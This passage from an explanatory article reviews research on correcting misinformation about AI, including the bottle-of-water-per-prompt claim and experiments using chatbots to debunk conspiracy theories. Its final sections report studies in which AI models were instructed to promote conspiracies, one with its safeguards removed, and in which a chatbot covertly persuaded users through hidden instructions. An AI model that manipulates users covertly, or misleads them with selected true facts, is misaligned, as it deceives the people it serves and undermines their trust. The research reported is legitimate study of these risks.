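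Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), found much the same pattern in real answers. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, for instance that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. Some then read a correction, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief in a claim rose by at least 2 points for about 13% of people who had read its correction, compared with 24% of people who had read no correction. Without the second group, researchers could have mistaken the 13% for harm caused by the corrections.

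The share of people whose belief rose after a correction varied between claims, from about 5% to 32% in the first experiment. To find out why, the researchers measured how consistently people who saw no correction answered each question three weeks apart. Corrections appeared to backfire more often on claims that these people answered less consistently. Consistency accounted for 37% of the variation between claims in one experiment (r = −0.61) and 53% in the other (r = −0.73).

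The results did not clearly support either theory of why corrections backfire. The worldview theory predicts more backfire for claims that people find important or believe strongly, but the researchers did not find this. Unfamiliar claims did seem to backfire more, as the familiarity theory predicts, but people also answered questions about those claims less consistently. With only 21 claims, the researchers could not fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of inconsistent answers. They also did not recruit people with extreme beliefs, so the results may not apply to groups such as committed conspiracy theorists.

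Noise can also move the average of a small group. With about 30 people per group, as in the original vaccine study, two groups with identical beliefs will differ by half a standard deviation or more about one time in 20. Researchers who test several outcomes, dates and subgroups have several chances to find such a difference. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that worldview backfire has appeared only in subgroups, and not always the same ones. In an earlier review, they found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, which made up only half of the measures reviewed.

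This problem is likely to affect research on AI. Many people have never thought about whether a language model can have goals, and may give one answer today and another next month. A researcher who asks a single question like this before and after a correction should expect some answers to become less accurate, whatever the correction says.

### Distrust may matter more than repetition

The mixed result from 2023 concerned denials by people with something to hide. In one report, a city spokesperson said the cost of a stadium had not caused the city's budget deficit. In another, an athlete's agent said a failed drug test was not the reason for his client's absence. The experiment compared these with more trustworthy denials about a house fire and a car crash.

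When participants answered in their own words, the suspicious denials made them more likely to mention the cause that the spokesperson or agent had ruled out. One person reasoned that if officials were denying that the stadium was to blame, it probably was. But when participants used rating scales, the suspicious denials had no significant effect, while the trustworthy ones reduced belief. People who have never heard of a cause rarely write it down, so written mentions start near zero and have little room to fall. The suspicious and trustworthy denials also came from different stories, and other differences between those stories may have affected the results. The evidence is suggestive and needs replication.

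A reader can have good reason to believe a rumour more after hearing it denied. Suppose again that she gives the rumour about the chatbot and the hospitals a 60% chance of being true, but that the denial now comes from the chatbot's developer. She is certain that the developer would deny a true rumour, for fear of lawsuits, but thinks it would bother to deny a false one only half the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 60:40 to 60:20, so she now thinks there is a 75% chance that the rumour is true. Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust alone could not explain their result, because distrustful readers should ignore a correction rather than move the other way. That need not hold when the person issuing the correction has a motive to lie.

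An unprompted denial can raise suspicion even when its author has no obvious motive. Autry and Duarte found in 2021 that readers relied more on the idea of a blue car after being told that a car "was not blue", when nobody had said it was. The effect came from one story and was not statistically significant in a second experiment with more stories. Readers may have assumed that a writer wouldn't mention blue without a reason.

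AI companies are in much the same position as the city spokesperson, since most Americans distrust the companies' leaders. If OpenAI says that its models do not want to be free, some people who had never considered the possibility may start to wonder. Campaign groups that raise money by warning about AI can have the same problem, and may not be the best messengers to deny that such warnings are a marketing stunt.

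Nobody has tested corrections about AI risk yet, but the evidence from other subjects gives communicators more reason to worry about who issues a correction than about whether it repeats the myth.

### When to name a myth

A communicator deciding whether to name a myth has to guess how many readers have heard it, because the 2026 polls didn't measure this. Almost everyone knows the vengeful machine from films, but more specific stories are probably much less familiar. Many people who worry about AI will never have heard Harari's version of how GPT-4 hired a human to solve a puzzle, so an article that debunks it will introduce them to it.

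A correction may do little good for readers who have never heard the myth, even if it does them no harm. In the second of Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick's experiments, people who had seen the false claims scored 5.51 out of 10 a week later without a correction and 4.98 with one, an improvement of 0.53. For people who had never seen the claims, the improvement was 0.02. These figures imply an average gain of about 0.4 points if four-fifths of an audience has heard a myth, and about 0.1 if only a fifth has. A correction with an explanation should do better than the bare label used in that experiment, but its average benefit would also be smaller when fewer people have heard the myth.

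The following rule is an inference from this evidence, and nobody has tested it on AI risk.

Communicators should name a myth if much of the audience has heard it or is likely to hear it soon. They should name it once, say plainly that it is false, and give the true explanation. Someone who asks about a particular claim should get an answer even if the claim is obscure.

If few people have heard a myth and it isn't spreading, it is better to state only the fact. Repeating the myth probably won't make people believe it, but there is little to correct, and the myth may leave a bad impression or take up space that the fact could have used.

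If the audience distrusts the communicator, someone with less at stake should issue the correction, preferably with evidence that readers can check. If no such person is available, the communicator should avoid volunteering a denial of a rumour that people haven't heard.

In the city where people are blaming a chatbot for the hospital blackout, the utility company should therefore mention the chatbot and explain that a storm brought down the lines. In a city that the rumour hasn't reached, it only needs to mention the storm.

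## Writing a correction, with the claim about a bottle of water per prompt as an example

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020) offers a template that the utility company can use to write its statement mentioning the chatbot. The 22 researchers who agreed on the template include Reifler, who helped make worldview backfire famous, and Wood and Porter, who looked for it on 52 issues and didn't find it.

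The claim that every chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water is a good one to try the template on. It concerns environmental damage, one of the more ordinary risks of AI, and a writer can check it with arithmetic, unlike a forecast of extinction.

### Fact, myth, explanation, fact

The template has four parts:

1. State the truth in a few plain words.
2. Warn readers that a myth is coming, and mention it once.
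3. Explain how the myth misleads people.
4. State the truth again, so that readers finish on it.

The utility company might start with the storm, mention the post that blames a chatbot, explain that the chatbot had no connection to the power grid, and end with the storm. When the truth is too complicated for a short opening, Lewandowsky and colleagues say the writer can instead start with why the myth is wrong. This would suit a correction about how likely AI researchers think extinction is, which needs both a median and a range.

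They illustrate the third part with the argument that climate change must be natural now because it was natural in the past. They compare this to finding a murder victim and concluding that the person died of natural causes because other people have. Readers who learn to spot the faulty reasoning may recognise it in other myths.

Offering an alternative explanation has the strongest evidence of any part of this advice. Correcting a myth about a number doesn't leave a missing cause to explain, but readers who give up one figure will probably want another.

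Lewandowsky and colleagues also recommend explaining in detail why people believed the myth, how we know it is wrong, and why the alternative is right. Summaries of the evidence conflict on whether detail helps. Climate Matters' *Does Fact-Checking Really Work?*, a post on a University of Hamburg blog, reports that detail made no difference in the 2023 meta-analysis of science corrections, although Chan and Albarracín reported that detailed corrections did better. The post still recommends devoting more words to the truth than to refuting the error. If space is short, the history of the error is probably the first thing to cut, because Connor Desai and Reimers found no benefit from explaining whether a falsehood began as a lie or a mistake.

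The order of a correction's parts may not matter much. Porter and Wood found that fact-checks generally worked whether or not they quoted the false claim, and whether the verdict came early or late, according to the National Press Foundation's *The Truth About Fact Checking*. Longer explanations worked better.

Lewandowsky and colleagues think that, for someone delivering a correction, seeming trustworthy may matter more than seeming expert. Comparisons across experiments suggest that experts correct people more effectively than non-experts. But when researchers change only the source of a message, the source tends to matter less than the content. In one such experiment, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects.

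But neither of those sources had an obvious reason to lie, so the result doesn't show that an AI company could correct myths about itself equally well.

### Replies, articles and videos

Most people who see a false claim about AI online will never open a fact-check, but they may see a reply under the post. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested such replies on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. For some, four of the false posts had a short reply from another user saying the claim was wrong. Others saw the same replies with a link to a news organisation's fact-check.

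The table converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The first column of figures is approximate, calculated from the percentage changes the researchers reported.

| Country | Belief without a reply | Change with a reply | Change with a reply and a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28 | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Brazil | 48 | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| India | 50 | −2.7 | −5.3 |

Only the 5.3-point fall in India was statistically significant. British participants mostly disbelieved the posts already, so a reply had little to correct. Across the three countries, adding a link lowered belief by a further 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The lack of a clear benefit is a bit surprising because, although people couldn't click on the links, they could see the fact-check's headline and the news organisation's name.

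Although a reply doesn't replace an explanation, it takes a minute to write and everyone reading the thread can see it, so even a 3-point effect may be worth the effort.

Video may work better than text. In *I'll change my beliefs when I see it*, Dan and Coleman (2025) tested both on 1,093 people in Germany, using fact-checks about transgender women, cannabis, migration and climate change. The videos corrected misperceptions better, especially among people whose beliefs were false or uncertain. Dan and Coleman think this is because people find video more realistic and easier to process. They tested beliefs that participants already held, without first showing them a false story, so their experiment is closer to the case of public beliefs about AI than one with an invented fire.

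An older American test with 525 adults supports the same conclusion. Penn Almanac reports that people found a text correction about a project's promised jobs more confusing than the video versions. The videos were also better at correcting people's inferences about the project's wider economic benefits.

But people can believe a video is genuine without being persuaded by it. Tech Policy Press describes two 2021 surveys, with more than 7,500 respondents in total, that compared video with text using political adverts and popular clips about COVID-19. Video was more believable but not necessarily more persuasive. The clips were not fact-checks, so this doesn't contradict Dan and Coleman, but it is a reason not to expect filming a correction to work much better than writing one. Videos about AI are also harder to update. When Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the break-ins after 41 days,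 a writer could have updated an article in minutes, but copies of a video would have kept circulating.

Whatever the format, a correction made in advance can't respond to a reader's particular doubts, as a conversation can.

### From thirty prompts per bottle to one

The bottle comparison first appeared with a much lower estimate in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which calculated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would consume a 500 ml bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, co-wrote the paper.

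Data centres use water for cooling, much of which evaporates, and many of the power plants that supply them also consume water. The researchers counted both:

water = electricity × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-plant water per kWh)

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 watt-hours (Wh). The overhead is the total electricity that the data centre uses for each unit that its servers use. With American averages and 0.004 kWh per response, the sum is

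0.004 × (0.550 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169 litres

or about 17 ml, which comes to 30 responses per bottle. The result depends heavily on location, from about 10 responses per bottle in Washington State to 70 in Ireland.

In September 2024 the Washington Post published a new estimate that it had worked out with Ren. Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle of Water*, reported the main figures: a 100-word email written by GPT-4 used 0.14 kWh of electricity and 519 ml of water. The water averages from the earlier study nearly reproduce this result:

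0.14 × (0.550 + 3.142) = 0.517 litres

This version leaves out the overhead, perhaps because the 0.14 kWh already included it. With the overhead, the answer would be 592 ml.

The estimate rose from 17 ml to 519 ml almost entirely because Ren had raised the figure for electricity per response from 4 Wh to 140 Wh, or 35 times as much. Even in this calculation, only about 77 ml of the water was for cooling the data centre. Power plants used the other 440 ml, though many people who shared the figure thought the data centre used the whole bottle.

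### Whether the estimate was wrong or just old

Andy Masley, who used to run an effective altruism group in Washington, DC, has become the best-known critic of the bottle claim. In *I might have found the specific way*, he argues that the estimate was 50 to 250 times too high when the Post published it.

Masley's simplest argument starts from the servers that ran GPT-4, which each drew about 10 kilowatts. At that power, an email that used 140 Wh would have needed a whole server for 50 seconds. In practice, a server answers many prompts at once and spends a few seconds on each. He adds that other estimates for similar models never went above 3 or 4 Wh.

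Masley also tried to work out where the 140 Wh came from. In a podcast, Ren had described scaling up from smaller models, assuming, as many people do, that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Masley thinks Ren started from a model with 70 billion parameters and multiplied its energy use by about 26. If so, he suspects Ren made four errors.

| Suspected error | How much it inflated the estimate |
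|---|---|
| Counting every parameter, when GPT-4 probably used only some of them at a time | 6 times |
| Assuming that a longer answer needs proportionally more energy | 1.5 times |
| Starting from measurements of a research set-up less efficient than a commercial one | 4 to 20 times |
| Using the energy for about 150 words as the figure for 100 | 1.5 times |
| All four multiplied | 54 to 270 times |

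Dividing 140 Wh by the totals gives 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. Masley acknowledges that the errors aren't fully independent, so multiplying them is crude.

Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use* quotes a 2026 email in which Ren says the energy figure came instead from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a project that estimates the energy use of AI services. So Masley may have reconstructed the wrong calculation. But his argument about the servers doesn't depend on how Ren got the number, and it is a good reason to think the estimate was too high even in 2024.

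Ren defends the figure as the best possible estimate with the information available at the time, but he agrees that it "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". Since both men reject it as a description of chatbots now, a correction doesn't have to settle whether it was already wrong in 2024 or became wrong later.

Choosing a replacement figure is harder. EcoLogits now puts an email written by ChatGPT 5.5 at 6.11 ml, a little over a teaspoon. Google's figure for a typical Gemini text prompt is 0.26 ml, but *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that this leaves out the water used to generate electricity. OpenAI's Sam Altman has given "roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon" for an average query. Molly Taft notes in a WIRED article republished by Undark (2025) that Altman never explained what an average query was or whether his figure included training the model.

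| What the estimate describes | Water per prompt | Prompts per 500 ml bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-length GPT-3 response, 2023 | 16.9 ml | 30 |
| 100-word GPT-4 email, 2024 | 519 ml | 1 |
| "Average" ChatGPT query, 2025 | about 0.33 ml | 1,500 |
| Median Gemini text prompt, cooling water only, 2025 | 0.26 ml | 1,900 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 email, 2026 | 6.11 ml | 82 |

Quoting Google's figure against the Post's total would exaggerate the difference, because that total included water used by power plants. The comparable part of the Post's estimate is the 77 ml for cooling. As a rough check, *From Perception to Action* (2026) puts a ChatGPT prompt at 0.30 to 0.40 Wh, which comes to between 1 and 2 ml of water using Ren's American averages.

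Experts disagree about whether a data centre's total should include the water used by power plants. Jonathan Koomey, who researches the energy use of computers, told Taft that he increasingly thinks it shouldn't, since we rarely count that water for other industries. Masley estimates that about half of the water consumed by American electricity generation evaporates from lakes and rivers dammed for hydroelectric power, which would probably happen with or without data centres. Leaving out this evaporation would cut the 2023 estimate for Washington State from 47.5 ml per response to about 5.5 ml.

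Choices like these can greatly change the answer. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of water use by whole groups of data centres and found that differences in method could produce a roughly 24-fold spread in results for the United States. An honest correction should therefore give a rounded figure with a date, rather than a figure to the nearest hundredth of a millilitre.

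### Still in circulation in 2026

Masley lists three organisations that repeated the bottle figure in early 2026: Business Energy UK in January, and Newsweek and Katie Couric Media in February. He also lists a January 2025 article by Snopes, a fact-checking site. In May 2026 a University of Sussex student newspaper published Eliot (2026), *Does One ChatGPT Prompt Really Use a Bottle of Water?*, which describes the claim as all over social media.

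Eliot was sceptical of the claim but wrongly attributed it to the 2023 paper, which the article describes as estimating 500 ml for 20 to 50 questions and answers. That would be 10 to 25 ml each, which refutes the claim of a bottle per prompt. But Eliot then discusses how cooling systems and locations vary, and calls the statistic an oversimplification. A reader could finish the article thinking that a bottle per prompt is about right on average.

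The figure lasted partly because companies published so little to replace it. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) blames poor disclosure for several myths about AI's environmental effects, and argues that the companies also suffer when people overestimate the harm. Taft describes an Oregon city that fought a newspaper for months in 2022 to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used.

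A more pessimistic explanation is that people repeat the claim to show which side they are on, so no evidence will change their minds. The Algorithmic Bridge's essay *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues this, but contains no data on whether anybody's mind changed. Research on other polarised subjects suggests that corrections usually do shift factual beliefs a little, even among people with a political reason to resist. The dislike of AI may not shift, though. Taft suspects that many people who object to the water use don't think AI is worth any water at all, which is a value judgement.

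### A thousandfold error in a best-selling book

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* contained a larger mistake than the claim about a bottle of water per prompt. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Hao (2025) traces this to a government document that gave the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

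A quick calculation would have caught the error. Cerrillos has about 88,000 residents, and the document appeared to say that they used about 5.1 million litres a year:

5,100,000 ÷ 88,000 ÷ 365 = 0.16 litres per person per day

That is less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. With the right unit, it is about 160 litres, which is believable. Hao acknowledges that she should have checked whether the numbers made sense.

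Google's proposal allowed for 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. That is 1.045 times the 5.10 billion litres the residents used in 2019, so Hao corrected her sentence to say that the data centre could use more water than the whole population. She explained the mix-up and published the new sentence, the calculation and a picture of the faulty document. Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend this kind of detail, which lets readers check the correction without having to trust her.

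Masley, who spotted the error, and Hao still disagree about the right comparison. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao's figure is the most Google could have drawn, and critics think she should discount it because data centres normally use less than their limit. She replies that nobody agrees on how large the discount should be, and that companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, has asked to raise the limit for three data centres in Spain by 48%. Confusing the units was a factual error, but whether to use a maximum or a typical year depends on what the reader wants to know. Google dropped the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer, so neither ratio describes actual water use.

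Hao also corrected her statement that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Li and colleagues had projected that AI would withdraw that much (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres) but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, so her figure for consumption was about 11 times too large. Withdrawn water includes water that goes back to the river, while consumed water mostly evaporates.

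### What a smaller number leaves open

Correcting the bottle claim doesn't help much in deciding whether a town should welcome a data centre. If people wrote a billion emails a day with a chatbot, at 6.11 ml each, they would use about 1.6 million gallons of water, spread over many places. The Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day by itself. Data centres also train models, run searches and store files, so a town can't work out how much water a new one will need from the amount used per email.

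National totals can mislead in the same way. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's calculation that American data centres used about 0.2% of the fresh water that the country consumed in 2023, but a town can't draw on the whole country's water. Fengqi You, a professor at Cornell University, told Taft that data centres' water use is not a nationwide crisis but will be "a big problem" in places that are already short of water. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) weights water use by local scarcity. Requests at several data centres used nearly the same amount of water, about 0.1 ml each, but the weighted figure was almost 12 times as high at the most water-stressed site as at the least stressed.

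Ren himself raises these concerns. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, estimates that American data centres could account for 0.6 to 1.1% of the water withdrawn from public systems in 2030. He and his colleagues consider such annual totals fairly modest and worry more about the hottest days, when a data centre often needs six times its daily average. If it averages 1 million gallons a day, the local utility must have pipes, pumps and supplies for 6 million.

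Han and colleagues calculate that data centres could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If efficiency improves steadily, data centres could need 227 to 604 million. After a request for 6 million gallons a day for a data centre in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

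Operators can avoid most of this by cooling with air, but that takes more electricity just when the grid is under the most strain. At one company's planned sites in Louisiana, evaporating water cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35%. The trade-off may become easier, since Masanet expects newer AI servers, which can run hotter, to make air cooling efficient in many climates.

People who correct the bottle claim often compare AI with something that uses more water. Taft mentions a hamburger, at more than 400 gallons, and the leaders of an industry group have compared data centres with golf courses. Such comparisons are fair if someone feels guilty about using AI to write an email, but they don't help a town decide whether its reservoir is large enough. The results also depend on how water use is counted. At Sentient's rate for beef, a quarter-pound of meat takes only about 28 gallons, probably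 in large part because Sentient leaves out rainwater. A debunker who used the higher estimate for a hamburger and the lower one for a prompt would be making much the same mistake as the people who spread the bottle claim.

### How easily environmental messages change opinions

No published experiment seems to have tested a correction of the bottle claim. In the closest experiment, which the IZA Institute of Labor Economics published in November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI's energy use on 2,142 Americans.

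Some people read a short text saying that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read nothing. Each text cited either a scientific study or a news article. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

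The control group averaged 8.5, so people were slightly optimistic to begin with. The positive text raised the rating by 20.5 and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, equivalent to about 10 and 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The source each text cited made little difference. The positive text, for example, raised the rating by 20.4 when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news.

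The negative text also made people expect to use chatbots less and lowered their expectations of what AI would do for humanity. It raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, though by less than 3 points out of 100. The positive text raised support by nearly 8 points for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling. People who read either text felt less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, perhaps because they realised the subject was more complicated than they had thought.

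The experiment tested persuasion rather than correction, and people gave their ratings straight after reading, so the effects may have faded later. It also can't show whether AI companies would be as convincing as scientists or journalists. But it shows how far a few selected facts can move opinion in either direction, which is a reason to leave comparisons with burgers and golf courses out of a correction about water.

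### A model correction

The model correction below follows the four-part template and states the myth only once, but nobody has tested whether it works. It includes Ren's statement because he still publishes research on the strain data centres put on water supplies, so readers have little reason to suspect him of defending the industry. It also mentions that strain, because some readers will otherwise take a smaller number to mean there is no problem.

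> **Untested model correction.** Writing a short email with ChatGPT takes roughly a teaspoon of water, according to a 2026 estimate. You may have heard that it takes a whole bottle. That claim comes from a 2024 estimate for an older model. The 2024 estimate assumed far more electricity than current estimates do, and Shaolei Ren, the researcher behind it, says people should not apply it to today's systems. Large data centres can strain local water supplies, but writing one email takes only about 1% of a bottle.

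## Corrections delivered in conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot can ask someone why they believe a claim before trying to correct it. Someone who picked up the bottle claim from a headline may need only the newer figure, while someone who believes it because a data centre is straining the local reservoir needs a different answer. Researchers have tested chatbots as debunkers since 2024, mostly on conspiracy theories, and belief has usually fallen further than after other attempts to debunk such theories.

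### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each of them went through five steps:

1. They described a theory they found convincing, and the evidence for it, in their own words.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence.
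3. They rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true").
4. The model, which had their reasons and their rating, argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, in about eight minutes.
5. They rated the same sentence again.

A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

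In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. In both experiments, people who discussed their theory lost about 20% of their initial belief. In the first, 27% of them ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group, so most of them still leaned towards their theory after the conversation.

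The effect sizes, *d* = 1.15 and 0.79, are large partly because the analysis left out anyone who started below 50, which restricted the initial answers to half the scale and made their standard deviation small. With a standard deviation of 25, the same falls would give a *d* of about 0.67 and 0.49. These are still three or four times the 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for other ways of tackling conspiracy beliefs.

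Belief had not significantly recovered when the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after 10 days and two months. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but only by about 6 points more than in the control group.

A persuasive chatbot could talk people out of true beliefs as well as false ones. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. The chatbot did not significantly reduce their belief, but there were too few of them to estimate the effect precisely.

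### Taking the conversation apart

These results might occur because people trust a machine to be neutral, enjoy a patient listener, or give in to the length of the replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed such features one at a time in two new experiments with 2,193 people in total.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
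|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 10.9 |
| First | Told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| First | Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Nothing | 14.6 |
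| Second | Replaced the conversation with one message answering the person's reasons | 11.8 |
| Second | Had the AI chat about something irrelevant | 1.4 |

Of the changes tested, only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The model still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Belief fell by 1.4 points after an irrelevant chat in the second experiment, so the appeals to feeling may have lowered belief by only two or three points.

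The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so it could easily have missed a change that reduced the conversation's effect by a quarter. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which of them matters most.

The most useful result for people who write corrections is that the single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. One reply to the reasons someone gives may therefore achieve most of what a chatbot conversation can, and a well-informed person could write that reply. The chatbot's advantage is that it can write one in seconds for any theory people name.

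Relying on facts is risky because a model pushed to persuade may run out of true ones. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, in which replies packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive but also tended to be less accurate. There is plenty of true evidence about the moon landing for a model to use, but some subjects have less.

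### Misconceptions about money and the mind

Most misconceptions about AI risk are ordinary mistakes rather than conspiracy theories. The closest comparison may be mistaken beliefs about investing, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts future returns. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people to rate ten of these beliefs, then tried to correct the one each person held most strongly.

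The second study randomly assigned people to four groups. The results below use a scale from 0 to 100, half the length of the original scale.

| Group | Change in belief compared with the last group | Share whose belief grew stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tried to correct the belief | −25 | about 8% |
| A chatbot discussed the belief without trying to correct it | +1 | 28% |
| People wrote down their own reasons for the belief | 0 | about 20% |
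| People defined financial terms | – | 11% |

The 25-point fall is probably an overestimate. Ross and colleagues excluded people who strayed off the subject, but only from the first group, and kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of each of the others. If the missing 24% had not changed their minds at all, the fall would have been about 19 points. That would still be a large effect, and in another of their studies the change lasted at least 10 days.

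The second row matters more for AI because most people who raise a belief with a chatbot are using one that hasn't been instructed to correct them. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked the model, GPT-4o, for its own opinion of the ten misconceptions, some of its answers agreed with the misconceptions. A user who says that AI can't do any harm because it isn't conscious might therefore get a good objection or a reply that politely elaborates on the mistake.

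A correction can also be too simple. In a third study, replies pitched well below people's level of financial knowledge lowered belief by 14 points less than replies at their level, and readers found them less credible. Exclusions were even more uneven in this study, and only 44% of the group that received replies at their level remained in the analysis. A comparison with autocomplete is unlikely to persuade a software engineer who believes that language models can't pursue goals.

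It is less clear that a chatbot works better than a good text. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) tested both on 375 people who held false beliefs about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. The chatbot did better at first and after 10 days, but not after two months. The textbook-style texts addressed the myths only indirectly, so a text that refuted them directly might have matched the chatbot sooner.

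### The same method in reverse

A company or a campaign could instruct a chatbot to promote misconceptions instead of correcting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers randomly chose whether the model argued for or against the theory.

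| Model | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. People rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory, and said they learned more from them. A fourth company model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote theories and argued against them instead, which lowered belief by 14 points.

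The instruction to be accurate cut the harm by about two-thirds and left the benefit almost intact. Some harm remained because a model can mislead people with true statements. A chatbot could use true statements to exaggerate or understate AI risk too. It could tell a user that AI models have broken into several organisations' systems without mentioning that they were pursuing tasks their testers had set. Or it could give researchers' low median estimate of existential risk without mentioning how widely their answers varied.

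The version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised participants' belief by 13.6 points. They then learned that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. However, the correction came within minutes. Participants also had to sit through it to finish the study, while people misled by a chatbot at home may never see a correction.

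### When people suspect the chatbot

Conversations seem to work whether or not people think they are talking to a machine. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 955 people argued with GPT-4o. The researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and belief in other doubtful ideas by about 6, with no difference between the two groups. But fewer than half of the "expert" group later described their partner as human, so the experiment may not have been a strong test of whether thinking so matters.

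Neither label gave anyone a reason to suspect bias, but *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested messages that did. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a belief that conflicts with what most academic economists think, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the other party. The strongest version of the message also showed a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

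Without the message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by the equivalent of 30 points out of 100. With the strongest version of the message, it fell by about 22 points, or 28% less, and the share of people who abandoned the belief entirely dropped from 34% to 22%. People who saw the message wrote more and argued back, rather than disengaging as we might expect if they had decided to ignore a biased source.

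Suspicion therefore weakened the correction, but the correction still had an effect. *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, found a similar pattern. The conversations reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-step scale. Among people whose trust was well below average, belief still fell by nearly 11 points more than in the control groups. Neither result involved a subject in which the chatbot's maker had an obvious interest.

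### How rarely the subject comes up

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen belief. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without paying people to do this. The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. For one group, it had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

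The single open conversation moved opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly 12 points and 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100.

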